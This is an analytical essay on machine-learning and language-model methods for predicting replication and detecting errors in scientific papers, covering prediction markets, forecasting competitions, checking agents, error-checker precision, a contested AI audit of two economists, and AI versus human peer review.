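Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, tried to repeat the work and found duplicated papers in the training data. If one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model is tested on a paper it was trained on. They also found that the scores were correlated with language style, which they argued does not cause a study to replicate. AI Snake Oil's newsletter post *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*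 objected to any use of machine learning to choose which studies to replicate.

The objection about style is weaker for forecasting replication than for comparing subfields. A forecaster can use any feature that correlates with replication, whether or not it is a cause. But Youyou and colleagues also compared subfields, and if clinical psychologists write differently from social psychologists, a model that relies on style could score the two subfields differently even if their findings replicate equally often.

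*The Language of (Non)replicable Social Science*, by Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, tried to separate style from subject. The researchers assembled 299 replications, 42% of them successful, and built a baseline model from features such as the p-value, sample size, subfield, topic keywords and author details. They then added the text of each study. One method represented each word as 100 numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts, and averaged them over the text. Another counted words in categories such as positive emotion and certainty.

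Adding the text raised the average AUC from 0.696 to 0.725. It helped in about 70% of the 10,000 random splits, so the gain is modest and a small test could easily miss it. The text alone predicted about as well as all the other features together. When the team trained on papers published before 2012 and tested on later ones, adding the text raised the AUC from 0.673 to 0.820, although the later papers made up only about a fifth of the data.

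Studies that replicated tended to be written in detailed, complex and confident language, while the others were vaguer and more upbeat. Herzenstein and colleagues suggest that researchers often have a hunch about how solid a result is, and that this affects how they write. If so, wording predicts replication only as long as authors aren't trying to influence the model's score. They also found that adding the papers' text to the model's inputs brought its forecasts closer to prediction-market prices, so the traders may have been responding to wording too.

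These successes are less independent than they look because the same few projects supplied most of the replications. One psychology project provided 100 of the 144 effects from which Altmejd and colleagues drew their data, and later 96 of Herzenstein and colleagues' 299 studies. A pattern peculiar to psychology papers from 2008 could therefore have helped several models.

### Why SCORE's machines failed

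SCORE tested machines on a much wider range of papers. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's three systems, whose methods included artificial prediction markets, models built on interpretable features, and analysis of how a paper's arguments fit together. The systems' scores matched the general spread of expert opinion moderately well, but they failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

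One likely reason is that the teams designed the systems to predict expert judgments. This was a natural choice because SCORE had thousands of those and few replications, but it adds the systems' errors in predicting experts to the experts' errors in predicting outcomes. Suppose experts' scores correlate at 0.58 with outcomes, as market prices did in the data that Gordon and colleagues pooled, and a machine's scores correlate at 0.5 with the experts'. If the machine has no other information about the outcomes, its scores correlate with them at only 0.5 × 0.58, or 0.29. A few dozen replications would often be too few to detect a relationship that weak.

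The earlier models were also trained mostly on laboratory experiments in psychology and economics. SCORE covered fields such as political science and education, and many of its claims came from surveys or government statistics. In an experiment, a small p-value from a large sample is fairly good evidence. In an observational study with thousands of records, nearly any comparison can have a small p-value, and the result may depend more on how the researchers chose their variables.

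### Artificial traders

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) describe one such system in more detail in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. They had the outcomes of 402 actual replications to train on, 351 of them from psychology and economics. Only eight were from sociology, six from political science and five from education.

The artificial market is a crowd of simple trading programs. Each program represents a past study, described by 41 features, and trades only when a new claim has similar features. If the past study replicated, its program buys contracts that pay out if the new claim replicates. If the past study did not replicate, its program bets that the new claim won't either. If the study-plan paper resembled ten past studies, seven of which had replicated, the programs would tend to push the price of the replication contracts above 50 cents.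 During training, the programs that make money stay in the market and produce slightly altered copies.

In April 2023 the team ran this market on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields, whose outcomes were still unpublished. Every closing price was between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. Volunteers writing on PREreview with help from language models pointed out that this is hardly different from making the same guess every time. That is true of the yes-or-no predictions, but the published prices ranked the claims slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.62. With 30 claims, this could easily be luck.

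Chakravorti and colleagues also ran hybrid markets, in which researchers traded alongside the programs. They conclude that these matched or beat the artificial markets in most fields, and average error was lower in four of the six. But the hybrid markets predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly, one fewer than the artificial markets. Brier scores calculated from the published prices are 0.246 for the hybrid markets and 0.249 for the artificial ones. Giving every claim a 57% chance of replicating, the actual replication rate, would also have scored 0.246.

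The team also ran human-only markets in economics, sociology and psychology. Going by closing prices, these markets got 9 of 15 claims right, compared with 8 for the artificial markets and 7 for the hybrids. Differences of one or two claims are too small to show whether people and programs predict better together.

The results by field don't clearly support the idea that unfamiliar fields were the problem. The artificial market had its largest average error in psychology, the field with the most training data, though that average covers only five claims.

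### A public competition

The Center for Open Science set up the *Predicting Replicability Challenge* partly to see whether newer methods could do better. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and the Center gave them hundreds of past replication outcomes for training. For each new claim, teams received details of the article, the sentence or two that stated the result, and the effect size and p-value where available. One claim in the first round was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006). The teams returned a score from 0 to 1 for each claim without knowing how the replication had turned out.

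| Round | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top and bottom fifths of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 52% | 10 | 0 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 15 | 78% and 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 46% | 15 | 8 | 61% and 29% |

These results somewhat overstate the teams' accuracy because they use each team's best set of scores, chosen after the outcomes were known. Even so, no team in the first round beat the no-information Brier score of 0.25, though all ten beat random numbers, which would score about 0.33. Claims scored above 0.9 replicated about as often as claims scored below 0.1.

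Before the second round, the Center gave the teams the outcomes from the first. All 15 teams then beat 0.25, and median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%. The extra training data probably helped, especially because both rounds drew on SCORE claims. But seven of the teams were new, and the returning teams had time to improve their methods, so the data may not explain the whole gain. The organisers' preprint, *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that the best models roughly matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison. The Center for Open Science found that scores still overlapped a lot, clustering around 0.5 for claims that failed to replicate and near 0.6 for those that succeeded.

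In the third round, the claims were about health behaviour instead, and only eight of the 15 teams beat 0.25. The scores still separated the claims that replicated from those that didn't fairly well. But five of the original 46 replications were unfinished, which left just 41 claims, and a fifth of 41 is about eight. All 15 teams scored the same claims, so having more teams doesn't make up for having so few outcomes.

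Before that round, the Center had said that models would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a realistic answer to the shortage of reviewers. We can work out how far away that is using the parts of the Brier score. Suppose a forecaster gives half of the claims a score of 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and the two groups replicate at 61% and 29%, the rates for the top and bottom fifths in round three. The base rate is then 45%.

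- The base-rate term is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.
- Each group is 0.16 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.16² = 0.0256.
- The scores are off by 0.09 and 0.01, so the calibration error is (0.09² + 0.01²) / 2 = 0.0041.
- The Brier score is 0.2475 − 0.0256 + 0.0041 = 0.226.

Perfect calibration would remove only the 0.0041, lowering the score to 0.222. To reach 0.20, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would need to split the findings into halves that replicated at about 67% and 23%. The round-two rates of 78% and 33% would give 0.196 if they held for the whole upper and lower halves, but they describe only the top and bottom fifths, where separation should be easiest.

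The Center for Open Science suspects that poor calibration explains more of the decline in round three than poor resolution does. The example is compatible with this, because overconfidence can make a Brier score much worse. If the scores had been 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, with the same outcomes, the Brier score would have been 0.282, worse than answering 0.5 every time. Correcting the calibration would improve that score considerably, but not below 0.222.

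Even if the teams anchored on earlier replication rates, that error seems too small to be the main cause. Raising otherwise well-calibrated predictions by nine percentage points adds only 0.09², or about 0.008, to the Brier score. The teams that did very badly must have made larger mistakes, probably in their most confident predictions.

Nobody knows the lowest score a model could achieve. Altmejd and colleagues point out that replication involves luck, so even a perfect model would be wrong one time in ten if every effect were real and every replication had a 90% chance of detecting it. If half of a set of claims had a 90% chance of replicating and the other half had a 5% chance, someone who knew those chances would score about 0.07. If the chances were 65% and 25%, the same person would score about 0.21 and miss the Center's target. Vu and Faridani's estimates suggest that many significant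 findings reflect real but small effects, so many claims may fall in that middle range.

The Center promised to publish a fuller analysis of the competition in autumn 2026, but it doesn't seem to have done so by early December. Nosek, of the Center, told The New York Times (Zimmer, 2026) that AI was picking up some signal but would need to be much more accurate before anyone could use it alone.

### Language models as forecasters

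A model trained on a few hundred replications has no other information about human behaviour. A language model's training text includes a great deal of psychology and economics, along with ordinary accounts of how people act, so researchers can describe an experiment to it and ask it to predict the result.

Models can predict experimental results very well. In *Can large language models help predict results*, GPT-4 and 119 human experts forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between forecast and actual effect sizes was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts, and only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. In a second study, students forecast more accurately when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

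That was a single experiment, but Ashokkumar and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects across many social science experiments, including unpublished ones. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), which reviews this research, reports that language models have also predicted the outcomes of economic field experiments, though less accurately on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms.

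The approach has worked outside the social sciences too. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) asked models and neuroscientists to tell real abstracts from fabricated ones. The models were right 81% of the time and the experts 63%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*. A model specialised in neuroscience reached 86%. Today's models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

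However, predicting a study's result is different from predicting whether it will replicate. The original study-plan experiment found a gain of four points, and the replication found 1.8. A forecaster that predicted four points would look accurate against the published paper, even though that figure was too high. If published findings are often exaggerated, a model that has learned what papers usually report may have learned the exaggeration too.

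Other researchers use language models in place of human participants. They give a model the original study's instructions and questions many times, often with descriptions of different people, and analyse the answers as if they came from a human sample. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) calls this silicon replication and applies it to 156 experiments from psychology and management journals.

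*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such simulations could predict which of 14 studies had replicated. Nine had. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 55% for Qwen 2 7B to 77% for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o at 67%. For comparison, calling every study replicable gives an F1 of 78% for detecting the replicable ones, and calling every study non-replicable gives 53% for detecting the others. These results give little sign that simulation works as a test of replicability, but 14 studies are too few to show much either way.

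Saynova and colleagues also found that effect sizes were biased when the models' answers varied too little. A standardised effect is a difference divided by the spread of the answers, so if simulated students all score within two points of one another, even a one-point benefit from planning looks very large.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. They used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments in which people decided alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader. The simulations led to the same conclusion as the human data in all three individual experiments, and the effects pointed in the same direction in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would get at least five of those six directions right about 11% of the time. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to decide which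 treatments are worth testing on people.

The human experiments that GPT-4o simulated were published in 2022, before the model existed. One uses a famous psychology problem that asks people to choose between responses to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost. The model could have given human-like answers because it had learned how people respond to such choices, or because its training data described the results.

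Leakage, where a model's training data contains the answers it is tested on, is a serious problem for replication forecasts. Projects such as Many Labs have received so much discussion that a language model may have been trained on text about which findings failed. Asking it for a probability would then test its recall. Removing the title and the authors' names helps only if the model can't identify the experiment from its description.

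A common precaution is to test a model only on outcomes that came after its training data ended. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines this approach using forecasts of whether Phase 3 cancer trials would be completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, compared with 0.193 for the base rate. These scores are far better than any in the replication studies, but a completed trial can still reach a wrong conclusion. Completion may also be easier to forecast from public information, since a trial struggling to recruit patients can show signs of trouble long before it officially stops.

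The audit also found large differences in how the models expressed confidence. DeepSeek answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, though rescaling improved this to 0.148. Repeating a question changed most models' forecasts by only about two percentage points, but in a 150-trial subset about a fifth of DeepSeek's forecasts switched between 0% and 100% from one run to another, which an editor who asked for a credibility score only once could not detect.

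The safest protection against leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, as Altmejd and colleagues did, or while the organisers are keeping it secret, as in the first round of the Center's competition. SCORE's outcomes are now public. According to PREreview's critique, this would contaminate any rerun of the hybrid markets on the same claims. It would also contaminate tests of any language model whose training data include the results, so new models will need to be tested on new replications.

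## Can AI referees find errors by checking the work itself?

People can often check a reported error sooner than a forecast of replication, which they can't score until someone has run the replication. If a checker claims that a table doesn't match the data behind it, a person can open the files and look. On one benchmark of economics papers, the best checker now finds 99% of the known errors. It is less clear how many false alarms it raises, which matters a great deal when the papers belong to real people.

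### What a checking agent does

Suppose the psychologist who ran the study-plan experiment has posted her paper, her data and her code. A checking agent is a language model that can open files and run programs, and it might proceed like this:

1. It lists the paper's claims, such as that the planners scored four points higher than the other students.
2. It installs the software that her code needs and runs the code on her data.
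3. It compares the output with the paper. If the code gives 3.4 points, that is a discrepancy.
4. It reads the code for mistakes.
5. It tries other reasonable analyses, such as adjusting for earlier grades.
6. It reports what it found, usually with a grade for how serious each problem is.

Reading the code matters because rerunning faulty code only repeats the error. Suppose a line meant to remove test entries also deletes the six planners with the lowest scores. That would raise the planners' average by about a point and a half, and anyone who reran the code would get the same inflated result. Errors that survive a rerun seem to be fairly common. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, summarises a World Bank team's audit of 110 published economics and political science articles. The team could reproduce 85% of the articles, but 26 contained substantive coding errors, so the team must have reproduced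 at least nine that had errors.

An agent can also check a paper against evidence other than its data, such as a pre-analysis plan or, in machine learning, a released model. *The Utility of AI Tools in Auditing Adherence to Pre-Analysis Plans* (Clemens and Mahajan, 2026) examines whether economists stuck to the analyses they had committed to in advance. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, describes a paper whose claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters. The released version had trained 6.31%.

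That example came from a company's audit of all 168 papers chosen for talks at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the company's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in only 34, and at least 80% in eight. As 程 points out, failing to reproduce a claim is very different from finding fraud. Some papers came without essential files, some needed software versions that no longer worked together, and four relied on AI models that had since gone offline.

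When there is no code or data to run, a checker has only the text. In *ARA*, Riehl, Marin and colleagues (2026) built a system that maps a paper as a network leading from data through methods to results. It rates how fully the paper describes each step and how well the steps connect, and the paper's score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The system was 61% accurate on three reproducibility benchmarks. A low score could be a useful warning that nobody could redo the work from the description, but a fully described analysis with a bug in it would still score well.

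A paper's text is an even weaker guide to its reliability when AI wrote it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 AI-written papers and found integrity defects in 114. The article treats this as a sign that checking the final manuscript can catch little.

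### From checking to replicating

Even the most thorough check of old data can't show whether a finding will recur in new data, but some agents have begun to test that too. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) mentions a project by Muravyev, who used language models to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles from the underlying databases. He then re-estimated 1,005 of them on data from after the original study period. This is much easier in finance than in most fields, because markets produce new data every day.

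Elsewhere, finding new data is often the hard part. In *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to repeat the work of human teams on 39 SCORE claims, of which 20 had replicated and 19 had not. An agent had to extract the details of the original study, search the web for suitable new data, write a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim had replicated. The agents were good at designing and running analyses but struggled to find the data. The researchers had expected this and supplied datasets for the later stages, so that a failed search wouldn't affect the rest of the test.

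The models in that test ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and newer ones may well search better. But 19 of the 39 studies were experiments, and their new data could only come from recruiting participants.

Some of the agents' wrong verdicts came from translating code, a problem that better searching would not solve. Much social science code is in the language R, and translating it into Python made the agents' runs crash less often. But some translations lost information and gave wrong results, which are harder to notice than a crash.

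### Is agreement with the paper the right test?

One way to test how well a model reanalyses data is to compare its answers with the published results. Holtdirk and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, the data and one claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. They told it to compute its answer from the data instead of copying it from the paper, and they ran it five times per study. In 11 studies it never produced a usable effect size. In the other 169, its majority conclusion matched the paper's in 80% of studies, and its average effect size was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 24%. For some studies the original data weren't available, so the model had data from a replication instead, which lowered the agreement.

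Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of these studies.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

The model's higher agreement does not show that it is the better analyst. A program that ignored the data and repeated the paper's conclusion would score 100% on the top row. If the original analysis contained a coding error, a good reanalysis should disagree with it. Holtdirk and colleagues also point out that the human analysts were free to choose their own methods, while the model had instructions to test the claim using the paper. Its higher agreement may therefore only mean that it followed the original analysis more closely.

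Other results from the study support the same conclusion. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human analysts', which is indistinguishable from zero. A few very large discrepancies could be lowering both correlations, but if the model were simply more accurate than both the authors and the analysts, there would be no obvious reason for its estimates to correlate so much more strongly with the published ones.

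On the other hand, when the model had only the abstract, it came within 0.05 of the original effect in 22% of studies, almost the same as with the full paper, so it wasn't just following the methods section. Asking it to be sceptical instead of supportive changed that rate by only four percentage points. However, an abstract usually states the conclusion, and some of these papers may have been in the model's training data.

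A better test is to take the cases where the model and the paper disagree and work out which was wrong. Kohler and colleagues did this for 48 social science papers, giving models the raw data and a description of the method. According to The Economist's account, quoted in Cowen (2026), *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, the AI and the original papers were at fault about equally often, and with better models, the paper was at fault more often. So a discrepancy had very roughly even odds of reflecting a real problem with the paper. That makes it well worth an author's time to investigate, but it is far too weak as evidence to support a public accusation.

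The same caution applies to the largest exercise of this kind. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro collected the data and code for 4,452 articles from the five most prestigious economics journals and built a workflow that uses a language model to rerun each article's code. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices.

This sounds like a disaster for economics, but an article and its appendix can report hundreds of numbers. If every article reported 300 numbers and each had a one-in-200 chance of not matching, 78% of articles would have at least one mismatch even though 99.5% of the numbers were fine. Schwartz and colleagues say that the workflow doesn't aim to evaluate articles. They use the rerun partly to check that the model has understood the original code, before it looks for faster methods and possible extensions. In 496 articles it made a calculation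 more than ten times faster. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.)

The workflow also tested how much the results depended on single data points. Of 1,908 articles, 963 contained an estimate that changed by more than 100% when the model removed one unit from the data. In the study-plan experiment, removing a planner who scored 20 points above the group's average would shrink the four-point gap by only about 0.3 points. An estimate that doubles or vanishes when one unit is removed is much more fragile. But that estimate may not be the article's main one, and an estimate close to zero can easily change by more than 100% without affecting the conclusion.

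### Measuring recall with known errors

Measuring recall requires papers whose errors are already known. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built such a test in *Verifying the Verifiers*. Their project at the University of Zurich used AI to produce 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, far more than they could have people check, so they wanted to know whether AI could check them.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott began with a codebook of the mistakes that such a paper can contain, called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). A paper might name one data source and use another, or report a p-value that doesn't match its own analysis. The CRED benchmark measures how often a checker detects these types of errors. They ran its main test, which uses papers with one known error each, on 80 combinations of models and settings.

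The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of a checker that finds half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

The improvement is remarkable, but there are several reasons not to read 99% as the share of errors that a checker will find in a real paper. One is that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, as careless papers usually do. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested this effect on only 18 combinations, which don't include all the newest models. An author can partly get around the problem by fixing what the checker finds and running it again, but a journal can't do this if it checks each submission only once.

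The score also covers only the kinds of mistakes in the codebook, so missing any other kind doesn't lower a checker's recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say the list is incomplete and expect it to grow. The same performance may not hold for other models or in other fields. Torres reports that the choice of model alone changed the detection rate by 50 percentage points on errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers.

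Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that AI checkers' confidence scores are still too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. An editor who accepts the findings a checker is sure about and sends only the doubtful ones to a human will therefore accept an unknown number of mistakes. The alternative is to read every finding.

Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a checker that called every sentence in a paper an error would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision separately by having an expert judge the findings, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5. We therefore have no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall.

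### Why a checker with 99% recall can be wrong half the time

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a grave error. A checker with 99% recall flags 99 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 papers without a grave error. Only 52% of the 189 flagged papers then have a grave error, so an editor who rejected them all would be unfair to 90 sets of authors.

The result depends heavily on how common errors are and how often the checker raises a false alarm.

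| Papers with a grave error, out of 1,000 | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 100 | 83% | 10% | 83 | 90 | 48% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |

Going from February's recall to July's raises precision by only four percentage points, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% raises it by 40. So for an editor deciding what to do about an alarm, the false-alarm rate missing from CRED's headline is more important than the recall figure in it.

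The figure of 100 in 1,000 is roughly realistic for top economics journals. According to The Economist, in a passage Cowen quotes, the research-checking company Refine used several AI models to examine 100 papers that the top five journals had recently accepted. A person then looked over the serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. By contrast, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's checker found at least one severe error in 842 of the 1,000 AI-written papers from Zurich. The Economist warns that the two exercises aren't directly comparable, but if the rates are even close to right, the same alarm would be much more credible for an AI-written paper than for one in a top journal.

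The more points a checker examines, the more likely it is to flag a sound paper by mistake. Suppose it examines 40 points in each paper and has a 1% chance of wrongly calling any one of them a serious error. If these mistakes are independent, a sound paper has a 33% chance of getting at least one false alarm. The checker would then flag about 298 of the 900 sound papers, and precision would drop to 25%.

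Lists that mix trivial and serious problems are also hard to use. 程 describes a GPT-5 checker that reported at least one objective error in 99.2% of papers from leading AI venues, with an average of 4.7 per paper. Flagging nearly every paper doesn't help a reader choose between them. The share of papers with an error that could affect how readers interpret the results is more useful. It was 30.8% at the NeurIPS conference and 23.8% at the ICLR conference.

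A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one with the same error rates examines the 189 flagged papers. If its mistakes are independent of the first checker's, it confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms and only nine of the 90 false ones, which raises precision to 92%. But if both checkers misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the second will confirm the first one's mistake.

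### Who decides whether an alarm is right?

Reported errors are easiest to verify in mathematics, because a valid counterexample disproves a theorem no matter who found it. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, gives the results of an AI search for counterexamples to claims in mathematics preprints. The search found problems in 64% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but most of the problems were small. In 28% of papers, the intended meaning was clear but the literal statement had a gap. Another 30% had an error with a simple repair, and 6% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking.

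Of 137 papers from August and September, two (1.5%) had a major error. Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run their drafts through a model before posting them. This could explain the drop, though the two groups of papers may differ in other ways.

In other fields, an expert usually has to judge the work. In November 2026 the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined how the project found them. The project had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, and found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at only 659 papers, which were the 200 most cited and 459 that the project added later.

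Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to examine a few of the AI's claims about papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a paper reporting that simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so it wasn't an error. The AI's proposed correction relied on one method of calibrating the observations that astronomers generally avoid using alone. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 reported errors are the AI's own mistakes. A few cases from papers one expert happened to know aren't enough to estimate what fraction of the 872 are real errors, but they show that 872 isn't a count of confirmed errors.

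Asking more experts doesn't always settle whether a paper is wrong. In 2001 the economists Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson published a famous paper on how colonial institutions shaped countries' later wealth. Albouy published a critical replication in 2012. In *Seeking scientific consensus*, Buchner, Rose and colleagues asked 352 experts whether the original results had survived. The experts leaned slightly towards Albouy but reached no consensus. If an AI checker had flagged the 2001 paper, nobody could say with confidence whether the flag was correct.

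### The audit of Saez and Zucman

These problems arose together in October 2026, when an anonymous website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, published an AI audit of two economists known for their work on inequality and taxing wealth. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each examined every paper without seeing the other's work. They obtained the data where possible, recalculated the main numbers, looked up cited sources and questioned the assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute each finding, discarded those it refuted, looked for problems that both auditors had missed, and graded the remaining findings.

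According to the website, 138 papers contain 2,035 problems. It rates 147 of them as serious enough to change a headline number, and 69% of the papers have at least one problem with that rating. By its count, 97% of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction made the economists' claims look stronger than they were.

Less than a week before the US midterm elections, the economist Tyler Cowen promoted the audit on his widely read blog. In *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, Cowen (2026) called the audit extensive and thorough and wrote that "we need a radical revaluation of this work". Kelkar (2026), a colleague of Saez and Zucman at Berkeley, reports in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that Zucman called Cowen's promotion of the audit a hit job. Zucman replied that researchers around the world had scrutinised the work for years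 and that its code and data were public.

Kelkar notes that the anonymous auditor's website summarized its findings without providing the data or code behind them. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. is hopeful about AI audits because they make independent checking so cheap. But he argued that replications must be replicable too, and that the auditor's failure to meet this standard was reason enough to ignore the exercise.

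Pielke is right about the totals, because nobody outside the project can tell how many findings the third agent threw out, what instructions the agents had, or how often a human expert would agree with the grades. The method is better than a single pass by one model, since using two different models and trying to refute the findings should remove some mistakes. But the third agent could share the auditors' misunderstandings, and it added findings of its own. If one in ten of the 2,035 findings is wrong, the website contains about 200 false claims about the work of named people.

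Some findings also aren't errors in the ordinary sense. One paper assumes that shareholders bear the whole corporate tax, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it. The website lists this as a moderate problem, but economists can reasonably disagree about the assumption, and testing it is a robustness check. Another entry reports that the auditing agents couldn't reproduce a paper's numbers from the public files, but Kohler and colleagues' results suggest that the agents could easily be at fault.

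The method could produce a result as lopsided as the 97% figure even without bias. The third agent graded each problem by how far it undermined the paper's headline claim. Correcting a mistake that understated inequality would strengthen that claim, so the agent might well grade the mistake as minor, and the 97% figure excludes minor problems. Published findings also tend to be exaggerated, as the SCORE replications showed. A fair comparison would run the same agents, with the same instructions and the names removed, on papers by economists who reached the opposite conclusions. The website reports no such comparison.

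Ignoring everything on the website may still go too far. If an entry points to a specific number in a specific table, anyone can check it against Saez and Zucman's public files, regardless of who wrote the entry or how they found the problem. Years of scrutiny by other researchers don't rule out a particular mistake, since the World Bank team found many coding errors in published articles. Each entry is a lead, and it doesn't establish that the authors made an error until someone has followed it up.

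The difficulty is getting people to follow up on the findings. Answering all 2,035 at an hour each would take one person about a year of full-time work. Kelkar expects AI checking to help science when authors and checkers cooperate, and to overwhelm it with papers and counter-papers when they don't.

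## Are AI reviews and scores as good as human ones?

Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026) reports that the psychologist Paul Bloom gave Claude a paper he had already submitted to a leading journal. Claude recommended rejection and asked for two more studies, and Bloom wished he had consulted it before submitting. The advice about the studies could be useful even if the journal should have accepted the paper as it was, so whether a review helps the author is a separate question from whether its verdict is right. AI reviews do very well at helping authors. It is harder to tell whether their verdicts are right, partly because human referees so often disagree with one another.

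### How often do human referees agree?

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014 it did this with 166 papers, and *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of them, or 25.9%. Both committees rejected most papers, so they would have agreed on many even by chance. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other accepted only 50.6%. These figures imply that each committee accepted about 26% of the papers. Two committees choosing 26% at random would have disagreed on nearly 40% of them.

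NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and each committee again rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, 2026). Acceptance may be somewhat more repeatable at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites estimates that an accepted paper had a 75% chance of being accepted again in 2017 and a 66% chance in 2020. But *The Review Lottery* notes that reviewers' scores move closer together during discussion, which can make separate committees look more consistent than they would be.

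The 2014 experiment also led to an estimate that about half of the variation in scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the reviewer and not from the paper. If so, two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of about 0.5. Adding reviewers helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula shows how much. If r is the correlation between two single reviewers, the correlation between the averages of two separate panels of m reviewers is

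m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.5, the average scores of two panels of three correlate at 0.75, and those of two panels of six at about 0.86, provided the reviewers' personal quirks are independent. Even a good panel can miss the very best work. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites Brezis and Birukou's estimate that averaging three referees' scores identifies 80% to 87% of the best 15% of papers, but only 60% of the best 5%.

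### Which review is more useful to an author?

The most ambitious comparison so far is King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). It used 124 papers from rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on anonymised drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Ten of the papers had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. The reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality.

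Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for an AI and could search the web, averaging 12.4 searches per review. GPT-5.5, which is from a different company, judged the reviews so that no model would grade a related model's review. It compared each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

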